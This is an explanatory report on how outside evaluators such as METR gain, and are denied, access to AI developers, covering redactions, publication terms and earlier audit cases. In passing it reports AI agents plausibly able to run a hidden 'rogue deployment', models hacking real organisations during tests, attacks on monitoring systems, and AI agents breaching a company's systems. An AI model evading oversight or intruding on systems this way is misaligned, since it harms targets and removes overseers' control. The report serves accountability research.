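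### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the broader question of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI itself. If AI speeds up the development of its own successors, companies and governments have less time to notice and fix problems.

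The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

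Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone who has only the benchmark results can't tell whether progress sped up slightly or nearly tripled. METR settled on about two partly because of other evidence, much of which the public can't see.

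Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and say whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

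Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same and leave everyone with less time for safety work. But the same details are worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a given redaction. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

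METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version, and Brinsa quotes both. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

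The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out the company's doubt about whether the true figure was above or below two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Nobody could have reached that conclusion from the public version alone. This is probably the strongest case so far for letting an evaluator read internal documents, and METR's freedom to publish the comparison counts in Anthropic's favour.

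### Who controls the text

METR has worked under different publication terms in the past year. For its Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review.

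| Engagement | The developer's power over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, spring 2026 | Approve or refuse disclosure of non-public evidence | Some supporting context, without a public mark for each omission |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms | Some context about the internal model's training and use |
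| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Nothing |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review over which the developer had the broadest power had no redactions, while one subject to a narrower power had the most. The evidence probably explains this better than Anthropic's attitude does. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less sensitive information to disclose than a team that had spent eleven weeks with internal data. The terms still matter, since a developer that can veto a review may do so next time, and an evaluator who knows this may write more cautiously. But readers can't tell from the terms alone how much is missing from a review.

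Companies have also let METR publish unflattering conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator can publish criticism like this without revealing secrets because it concerns the quality of the company's argument.

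METR has tried to make redactions open to scrutiny. After METR redacted parts of its own evaluation of GPT‑5, staff member Lucas Sato publicly listed the kinds of material removed and said that removing it had not affected the conclusions. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. Anthropic had made five redactions, and METR thought it had appropriately labelled the four made to protect intellectual property.

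A company can avoid this kind of check by leaving sensitive evidence out of the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no redactions for METR to comment on and relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic summarised but did not publish. METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that evaluators' private judgment is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra notes that research on losing control of AI is at an early stage. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on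 judgment. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find mistakes in that judgment or use the evidence to develop better methods.

Anthropic sees the role of evaluators differently. It says that some of its information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Financial auditors work in roughly this way, but readers can understand a short audit opinion because the accounting rules behind it are public. Evaluators of AI risk have no such rules. Members of METR's team disagreed about how much Anthropic had accelerated, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell who was right. Anthropic's approach can give the public a well-informed opinion, but Cotra is right that standards will have to come from evidence other researchers can examine.

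### Saying what access an evaluator has

In the summer of 2026, AI safety researchers argued in public about whether evaluators should disclose their access. Anthropic had released Fable with safeguards that blocked some requests about AI research, and researchers wanted to know whether evaluators could use a version without them. It emerged that Apollo Research could not. METR staff replied that, as far as they knew, METR had made no public statement about its access except for models whose evaluations it had already published. They added that always working under Fable's safeguards would seriously hurt METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research.

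Someone then asked whether METR could complain publicly if a company refused access it needed. The answer was an informal guess from someone at METR who develops evaluation methods but does not run evaluations. METR could probably complain publicly eventually, normally in the evaluation report. If the company had not yet announced the model, METR would wait for the release and press the company privately in the meantime. If the missing access left METR unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe, it would also tell the government.

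In February, METR (2026) described a confidentiality policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The policy covers information about non-public access and relationships with AI companies. Secrecy makes sense for an unreleased model, when even the developer's name may be sensitive, but it is harder to justify for a model that anyone can buy.

Those who defended silence worried that if people knew one group had special access, others would ask the company for the same. Critics replied that a company can easily ignore such requests, and that evaluators should not make the companies' arguments for them. Security is a better reason for silence, at least about dangerous capabilities, because an evaluator known to have a model without safeguards becomes a more attractive target.

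That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to an evaluator who had only the ordinary version, since a thief couldn't steal the special version from them. But if evaluators spoke up whenever a developer refused them access and stayed quiet otherwise, their silence would reveal that they had the special version. Evaluators can avoid this by never commenting on their access, but then the public doesn't hear about refusals.

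Disclosure in the published evaluation avoids most of this problem, because the access may already have ended by then. METR did this for GPT‑5.6 Sol, stating that OpenAI had given it a version without the usual filters for testing before release. A refusal that prevents an evaluation altogether is harder to disclose, since there may never be a report to mention it in.

### The terms proposed for embedded assessments

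Charnock and colleagues have set out the most detailed terms so far, particularly for embedded assessments. Their central demand is access parity, meaning that evaluators should get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators should also get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, covering methods, evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. The developer may check a draft for factual errors and redact sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether any redactions matter to its conclusions. The developer then publishes a list of the recommendations it will adopt, with a plan for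 carrying them out.

Charnock and colleagues also propose a route for concerns that a company ignores. A senior employee responsible for safety would review the findings first. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, they think the most serious cases should go to a government body if the other routes fail. They suggest that contracts also preserve whistleblowers' rights and include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

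The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. In Charnock and colleagues' summary, evaluators should have full editorial control and should disclose and manage conflicts of interest. They should also avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess and accept no payment or reward that depends on the result.

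Anthropic has gone furthest in accepting such terms. In September, Dario Amodei committed to giving evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. He also proposed to limit redactions to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the six METR employees who started at Anthropic in October have nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can, however, require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

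Sam Altman made a commitment at OpenAI but did not give the same public detail about what evaluators could publish. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for the idea.

### What the terms would have changed

Judging by the engagements of 2026, these terms would remove some limits but not others. With access parity, the evaluators at OpenAI could probably have looked at data in the company's systems without requesting each dataset. But they might still have been unable to query the main model, because parity gives evaluators only the access that employees have, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query it either. Whether parity would have let them investigate questions about training depends on who sets the scope, which Charnock and colleagues leave to an agreement between the two sides.

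Narrower redaction rights might not have changed the November assessment much. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is commercially sensitive almost by definition, so most of what Anthropic removed could plausibly fall within one of Amodei's four categories. The new rule would stop a company from removing a finding merely because it was embarrassing, but the company could still remove an embarrassing finding that was also commercially sensitive, and the evaluator could tell readers only that something important was missing. Neither Amodei's proposal nor the terms from Charnock and colleagues, as described, includes an outside referee who could overrule a redaction.

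The Forum's condition of full editorial control has a similar gap. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues would fail it because Anthropic could veto publication, even though Anthropic removed nothing. METR had sole control of its conclusions in the November assessment, so that assessment would probably pass, but readers could not see most of the best evidence. The condition needs to be paired with one on redaction, or a company can meet it while publishing very little that outsiders can check.

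Giving reasons for refusal would help evaluators more than the public, because Charnock and colleagues ask the developer to explain a refusal to the evaluator, who may have signed a confidentiality agreement. They do want reports to describe any constraints on access. Developers could also give evaluators an explicit right to publish a list of refused requests, with the company's reasons where they aren't sensitive. This would be easy to add and would settle much of the summer's argument about disclosure.

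The strength of these terms also depends on the contract. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses, under which a developer could block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the most important reports. Charnock and colleagues ultimately recommend guarantees against blocking publication.

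Even a contract without an exit clause binds only the companies that sign it. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments may expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part. A company can also agree to generous terms for one assessment and worse terms for the next. In 2025, after an early review for Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process.

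Evaluators have some bargaining power, because few organisations can do this work and companies want the credibility it brings. If all the Forum's members refused engagements that didn't meet its conditions, a developer would find it harder to find a respected evaluator for a weak assessment. The developer could still hire an evaluator outside the Forum or go without one.

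## Cooperative research access and adversarial accountability access

Even the best terms for evaluators depend on the developer agreeing to them. Some critics think this matters more than the terms themselves, because a company has little reason to agree to an examination by people who suspect it of wrongdoing. These critics distinguish cooperative research access from adversarial accountability access.

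Cooperative research access is access agreed with the developer, mainly to produce knowledge or improve the model. Adversarial accountability access does not depend on the developer's goodwill, and outsiders use it to check the developer's claims and expose failures. In their typical forms they differ as follows:

| | Cooperative research access | Adversarial accountability access |
|---|---|---|
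| Who initiates it | The developer, or an outsider who applies to the developer | A regulator, litigant, journalist or researcher, often because they suspect a problem |
| Who must consent | The developer | Nobody at the developer; access comes from the law, a court case, or what users can see and pass on |
| Purpose | To learn something or improve the product | To check a claim or establish who is responsible for a harm |
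| Who sets the question | Both sides, usually in a contract | The outsider, or the law that grants the access |
| Who controls publication | Whoever the contract names; developers often keep a right to review or redact | The outsider, within the general law on secrets and privacy |
| What happens after a bad finding | The developer usually gets time to fix the flaw first, and can decline to renew the access | The finding can lead to publicity, a lawsuit or a penalty, and the developer may contest it |

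"Adversarial" has a second meaning in AI safety, which causes some confusion. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means attacking a system to find out how it fails, and developers often ask for it. METR's attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI were adversarial tests, but the access was cooperative because both companies had agreed to them. Conversely, a website's owner may fight a project in which a researcher quietly collects the advertisements the site shows to volunteers, even though the researcher isn't attacking anything.

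### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers worked out most of this distinction in disputes over hiring software and social media, before anyone negotiated access to frontier models. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) separated internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the company, from external oversight, by people with no such tie. A consultant hired by the company therefore counts as internal, even though many people would call the consultant's work a third-party audit. They wrote that if the company picks the consultant, decides the scope and controls what happens afterwards, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself.

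Raji and colleagues also compared audit systems in other industries. Ten of these were third-party schemes, in areas ranging from organic food to nursing homes. The audited company chose and paid the auditor in six of the ten, so this arrangement is less unusual than critics of AI companies sometimes imply. But all six required auditors to have some form of accreditation, and all ten gave auditors access to information the public could not see. AI auditing had neither feature when they wrote, and they considered the lack of access its most serious weakness.

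### The pymetrics audit

The best-documented cooperative audit from that period was of pymetrics, a startup that screened job applicants by having them play twelve short games. Its software learned how an employer's best performers played and identified applicants who played similarly. The company said that every model it released met the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US regulators under which the lowest pass rate of any group must be at least 80% of the highest. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women must pass.

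In 2020 Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues at Northeastern University checked this claim. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, they called their approach a "cooperative audit" because they were outsiders but pymetrics gave them source code, internal documents and time with its staff. Under the contract, pymetrics paid in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw the results. It had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly. The auditors kept final editorial discretion and the right to publish unfavourable results, and they put the contract and the budget online.

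They also kept their tests secret from the company and tried to defeat its safeguards. They fed a copy of the software the kind of manipulated data that a dishonest employer might supply, but never got it to produce a biased model without raising an alarm. But they found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics employee from releasing a model without running the bias test. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

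Critics objected mainly to the audit's scope. Before starting, the auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also didn't examine whether the games predicted job performance, which they said was beyond their competence as computer scientists. Raji and colleagues argued that letting pymetrics help frame the questions had compromised the audit's independence.

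In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Mona Sloane of New York University criticized audits like this more broadly, treating bias audits as a promising idea that current approaches carried out poorly. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) then proposed that auditors of hiring tools examine the assumptions that justify using the tool, as well as whether it works as intended. For example, selecting candidates by coin toss would give every group the same pass rate and so satisfy the four-fifths rule, but it would not help the employer identify who could do the job.

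Wilson and colleagues had a reasonable defence for using the regulators' standard, since an auditor needs a fixed standard to say whether a company passed. pymetrics had been interested in testing combinations of groups, but the regulators did not recognise such combinations. Choosing a less accurate model to satisfy a standard outside the regulations could also have exposed the company to a legal dispute. The auditors listed their exclusions at length, but an employer who hears only that pymetrics passed an independent audit will not know about them.

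The audit excluded pymetrics's yearly checks on real applicants, and that may have mattered a good deal. The auditors checked the bias test that the company ran before releasing a model, which used past players for comparison. According to a blog post by Classet, a Stanford-led team later analysed 4.1 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. In roughly one role in ten, the tool selected some group at a rate low enough to invite scrutiny under federal guidelines. The company's own audits had averaged all the jobs together and found no bias. This doesn't contradict the Northeastern result, because a model can pass on a reference group and fail on the people who actually apply. But the audit didn't cover how the tool treated real applicants, which is what applicants would most want to know.

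The terms of cooperative audits vary widely. HireVue, which sells automated interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues report that ORCAA reviewed documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue announced the results itself and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read them. Engler (2021), in *We're using AI more and more for hiring*, examined early audits of hiring tools and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

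### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory wanted to know who was paying for political advertising on Facebook and whom the advertisers were trying to reach. Without asking Facebook for permission, they built a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed to volunteers, along with Facebook's explanation of why each volunteer had seen them. This let the team look for political ads missing from Facebook's public archive.

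Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. It said the extension collected data in breach of its terms, and cited its duty to protect privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Disabling the accounts also cut the team off from data tools Facebook offered to researchers in general.

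Other uninvited researchers met similar resistance. Raji and colleagues mention that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs.

The Ad Observatory only partly fits the definition of adversarial accountability access. Its researchers chose their own question and needed no approval to publish, but they needed Facebook accounts, which Facebook could take away without going to court. They could also see only what appeared on volunteers' screens, so they could not examine the system that decided who saw which ad. The National Fair Housing Alliance, several other organisations and individual job seekers got further by suing. Raji and colleagues report that the plaintiffs, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, demanded access to study discrimination in Facebook's ad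 delivery as part of a legal settlement. This kind of access is deep and does not depend on the company's goodwill, but few research groups can afford a lawsuit to get it.

### "Independence by permission"

While Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) was in dispute with the Ad Observatory, it was also working with 17 outside academics on the largest studies yet of how its platforms affect an election. During the 2020 US presidential race, the company let them run experiments on Facebook and Instagram that no outsider could have run alone. Some users agreed to deactivate their accounts, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order the algorithm chose.

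The academics had guaranteed control over the research design, the interpretation and the framing of the papers. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* adds that they secured the right to publish whatever they found without interference. Meta covered the cost of the research but paid the academics nothing. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes them as having "full operational and intellectual independence".

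The project also had its own observer. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team, as well as others with research funders and outside experts. When the first four papers appeared in 2023, Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But Wagner also concluded that the project was not a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner explained how the permission worked:

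- Meta could refuse a proposal on privacy or legal grounds, and it rejected suggestions for inventing new features that might reduce polarisation.
- The academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses over a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on individual users.
- Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, Meta refused a team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have done something with network data after all, because another team on the project was using a different kind.
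- Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first. They had also expected these to show the smallest effects, and many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

There may be innocent reasons for this. Wagner thought the remark about network data could have come from a misunderstanding, and the papers on the experiments were also the quickest to complete. But after watching the project for three years, he still couldn't tell whether Meta had steered it, and readers of the published papers would have much less information than he did.

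The sharpest public dispute was over what the results meant. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the platforms' key features do not cause harmful polarisation by themselves. Wagner, some of the researchers and officials at the journal *Science* objected that Meta was overstating the findings. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Meta asked *Science* to add a question mark to the headline of its coverage, "Wired to Split". *Science* considered its presentation fair. The academics had full control over their own text but not over how Meta, which had funded the work, would use it, though they did persuade the company to hold back Clegg's statement until after the papers came out.

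### Four hard cases

The definitions of cooperative and adversarial access combine how outsiders get access with what they want to do with it. These usually go together. When they don't, it helps to ask whether the developer could have stopped the examination by refusing. If it could, the access is cooperative, however critical the examiner is.

A company may pay an evaluator to test a model before release and give the evaluator full editorial control. The pymetrics auditors had nearly this arrangement, though they examined a product already on sale. Editorial control protects the evaluator's findings, but the company can still leave out questions it would rather avoid or decline to commission an evaluation of its next model. The access is therefore cooperative, even if the evaluator uses it to check the company's claims.

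A government institute whose only access comes from a voluntary agreement depends on the developer's consent as much as a university does, even though its public funding and mandate make it look more like a regulator. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute in September, although the institute's mandate had not changed. The UK government could obtain adversarial access by another route, such as a court order or a statute.

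In a bug bounty, a company offers to pay anyone who finds and reports a security flaw under published rules. This is still cooperative access, because the company writes the rules and chooses which systems they cover. But it consents in advance to everyone who follows the rules, so it can't easily exclude a researcher it dislikes. Researchers also decide where to look within those limits. Raji and colleagues suggest that public bodies could run bounties on AI systems instead of the companies being examined. That would remove most of the company's remaining control, provided the public body could also authorise the testing.

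Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems is the hardest of the four to classify. Four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded the cybersecurity startup in 2026. On 26 October it became public that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through other companies' business software. Cathedral said the agents had reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights.

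The work took place under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off Cathedral's access the same day. It also says that Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its testing, and that it exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says that it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) noted that nobody had independently settled the dispute and that Cathedral's report was still a draft.

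If Cathedral kept to the rules, this was cooperative access that ended in unwelcome publicity. If it broke them, some of the access may have gone beyond what Anthropic had agreed to. Accountability access also depends on purpose, so entering without permission isn't enough to qualify. Cathedral's purpose was at least partly commercial. It sells security services, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, adds that at least three federal agencies have contracts with it and that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic.

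Anthropic confirmed the central fact of the finding, but the public has to rely on two interested parties for how serious the breach was and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic both wrote those rules and accuses Cathedral of breaking them. A neutral body with access to both sides' logs could probably resolve much of the dispute.

### Why research access may not be enough

Critics use the distinction to argue that a company cannot meet a duty of accountability by being generous to researchers. The argument can be set out like this:

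1. A company is accountable for a risk only if someone acting for the public can demand answers about it, and can act on them if they are bad.
2. Under cooperative access, the company can turn down a question, a dataset or an examiner, and the most it usually risks is some bad publicity.
3. A company can therefore honour every research agreement it signs and still leave its most serious risks unexamined.
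4. So cooperative access, however deep, does not discharge a duty of accountability.

This definition of accountability matches how people use the word elsewhere. They wouldn't call a restaurant accountable for its hygiene just for letting in the inspectors it likes. A defender of the companies could reject the definition on the grounds that a developer owes the public a safe product, and that if the product is safe, an unanswered question wrongs nobody. But the public can't tell whether the product is safe unless somebody can ask.

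The objection is to using research as a substitute for accountability. It doesn't imply that cooperative research is unreliable, and Wagner trusted the Meta studies but still rejected them as a model. Companies have some reason to substitute research for accountability. Clearview AI, for example, claimed 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, using a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim didn't address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

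Munger's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of the research itself. Munger regards the Meta studies as the field's best-crafted and most ambitious work. But platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat the experiments, and it isn't clear how far the results apply elsewhere. Munger therefore wants regulators to make platforms measure and disclose their own effects, and not to rely on academics to discover them.

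Accountability questions often differ in kind from research questions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during its own tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, listed questions that it said Anthropic had not fully answered. Some of these would interest any safety researcher, such as what instructions the models had and how they reasoned. Others concern the company's conduct, including whether anyone had warned it beforehand and whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. A researcher studying the models would have little reason to ask about warnings, and a research agreement would be unlikely to cover them. The letter also shows how hard it is to obtain adversarial access. Its purpose is accountability, but a letter from a legislator can't compel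 an answer.

### The case for cooperation

Defenders of cooperation reply that without a company's help, outsiders often misunderstand what they see. The Meta academics learned how the company stored and structured its data, which they could not have worked out from outside. The Northeastern team needed the source code to discover that an employee could skip the bias test. Raji and colleagues cite research in which unannounced nursing home inspections gave better information about the quality of care, but announced ones could be better at revealing organisational problems. Staff who know an inspector is coming can tidy up, but they can also prepare records and explain how things work.

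This is a strong argument for deep access, but only a partial one for access by consent. Nursing home inspectors in the United States also see clinical records and interview people, and the home doesn't choose the inspectors. But legal power can't make employees willing to help. An inspector can demand a document, but may never learn which one to ask for unless an employee mentions it. The Meta project suggests that consent doesn't guarantee such help either, since the academics had a friendly relationship with Meta's researchers and still may not have heard about data they could have used.

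A second reply is that hostility makes companies disclose less. If any admission can end up in a headline or a lawsuit, employees will write less down and lawyers will approve every answer. Wilson and colleagues wanted audits to be constructive so that more companies would volunteer. The US board that inspects accounting firms makes a similar concession by agreeing not to publish certain defects if the firm fixes them within 12 months, though the firm cannot refuse the inspection.

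Hostile scrutiny has also revealed information that cooperation had missed. For years, the US government's regular test of facial recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups. The government began measuring them after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit of commercial systems, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Repeated outside audits also showed that Facebook's job and housing ads still discriminated after the company had said this would stop. Companies may well volunteer less information when they feel under attack, but the public can still end up knowing more. The reply that hostility discourages disclosure is strongest where outsiders depend on voluntary disclosure for nearly everything, as they currently do for the internals of closed AI models.

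One body might also be able to do both jobs under separate terms. The US Food and Drug Administration relies heavily on companies' own test data when it assesses AI-based medical devices, and it also audits clinical trials in response to complaints. An AI evaluator could likewise study a model with the developer's help and have a separate power to investigate suspected failures even if the developer objects. METR already does research inside Anthropic and publishes criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic has to agree to both, so METR serves both purposes with only cooperative access.

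The main danger in combining the two kinds of access in one body is that investigators may be lenient with a company they already know. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, in which inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Using different staff for investigations would help, but they would lack some of what the research staff had learned about the company. The body would also need a rule about what the two teams may tell each other. Employees will stop talking to the researchers if everything they say reaches the investigators, but a complete ban on sharing would force a researcher who finds evidence of serious danger to keep quiet about it. The rule would need an exception for such evidence, and the developer's employees would have to know about the exception before they started talking.

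## Permission that can be withdrawn, compared with a right

A developer that gives outsiders access can usually withdraw it later. Critics say that researchers have only a permission when they need a right. But "right" has several meanings, and some kinds of right protect a researcher who has annoyed a company much more than others. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished them in the 1910s by what the other party must do or lacks the power to do.

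In Hohfeld's terms, a person has a privilege to do something if they do no wrong by doing it. A researcher admitted to a company's research programme has a privilege to use the company's model. The company also has a power, meaning that it can change the researcher's legal position. It can use this power to end the privilege, so the researcher's access is a revocable permission.

Protection from punishment is closer to what Hohfeld called an immunity, which a person has when someone else lacks the power to change their legal position. A company that promises not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts gives them something like an immunity, but only as far as the promise binds it. If the company can rewrite its policy next week, it still has that power and has only said it doesn't plan to use it.

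A claim goes further because it puts a duty on the other party. If researchers have a claim to access, the company has to provide it, and a court or regulator can enforce that duty.

Suppose a linguist is studying whether a chatbot's safeguards work as well in Zulu as in English. She has an ordinary paid account, and the developer has also let her fine-tune the model. She finds that the safeguards often fail in Zulu, and the developer thinks her paper is alarmist. Her reviewers want one more experiment, and she hopes to repeat the study on a new model that the developer is about to release.

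If a researcher has only permission to use a developer's models, the developer can close her accounts at any time without giving a reason. She can still publish the results she has, unless she signed an agreement that prevents it, but she can't run further experiments or find out whether a new model is better.

If the company has promised her protection, it can't sue her or close her paid account over the study. She can run the reviewers' experiment if it takes only ordinary queries. But the company can decline to renew her fine-tuning access, and it doesn't have to give her any more access to the new model than it sells to everyone.

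If a researcher has a right that covers fine-tuning and new models, the company must let her fine-tune a new model. She may have to meet conditions, and the company can still say publicly that she is wrong.

### How the power to withdraw access deters research

Critics argue that the power to withdraw access affects research even if the company never uses it. A researcher's account usually supports more than one project. These may include a student's thesis, a funded study and a paper under review, all of which stop if the company closes the account. A researcher who can't tell which finding would provoke the company has a reason to avoid the whole subject.

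Even a small risk of losing access can change what a researcher studies. Suppose the linguist values a safe study at 10, a sensitive one at 12, and her continued access at 50. She will choose the safe study whenever she thinks the sensitive one has more than a 4% chance of ending her access, because 4% of 50 is 2, the difference in value between the studies. The company doesn't have to threaten her, and it may have suspended very few researchers, since those most likely to provoke a suspension have chosen to study something else.

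It is hard to test whether fear of losing access changes what researchers study, because a company could go years without suspending anyone whether its researchers are afraid or not. A better test would compare what researchers study on closed models with what they study on models whose weights they can download, where they have no account to lose. The size of the effect also depends on the researcher. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on a single model has more to lose from a suspension than someone with a permanent post and accounts at four companies.

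### The seven companies in 2024

The best-known evidence comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most barred users from jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it would normally refuse), but Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing as long as researchers immediately reported any harmful output.

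OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but the promises covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they enforced their rules, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

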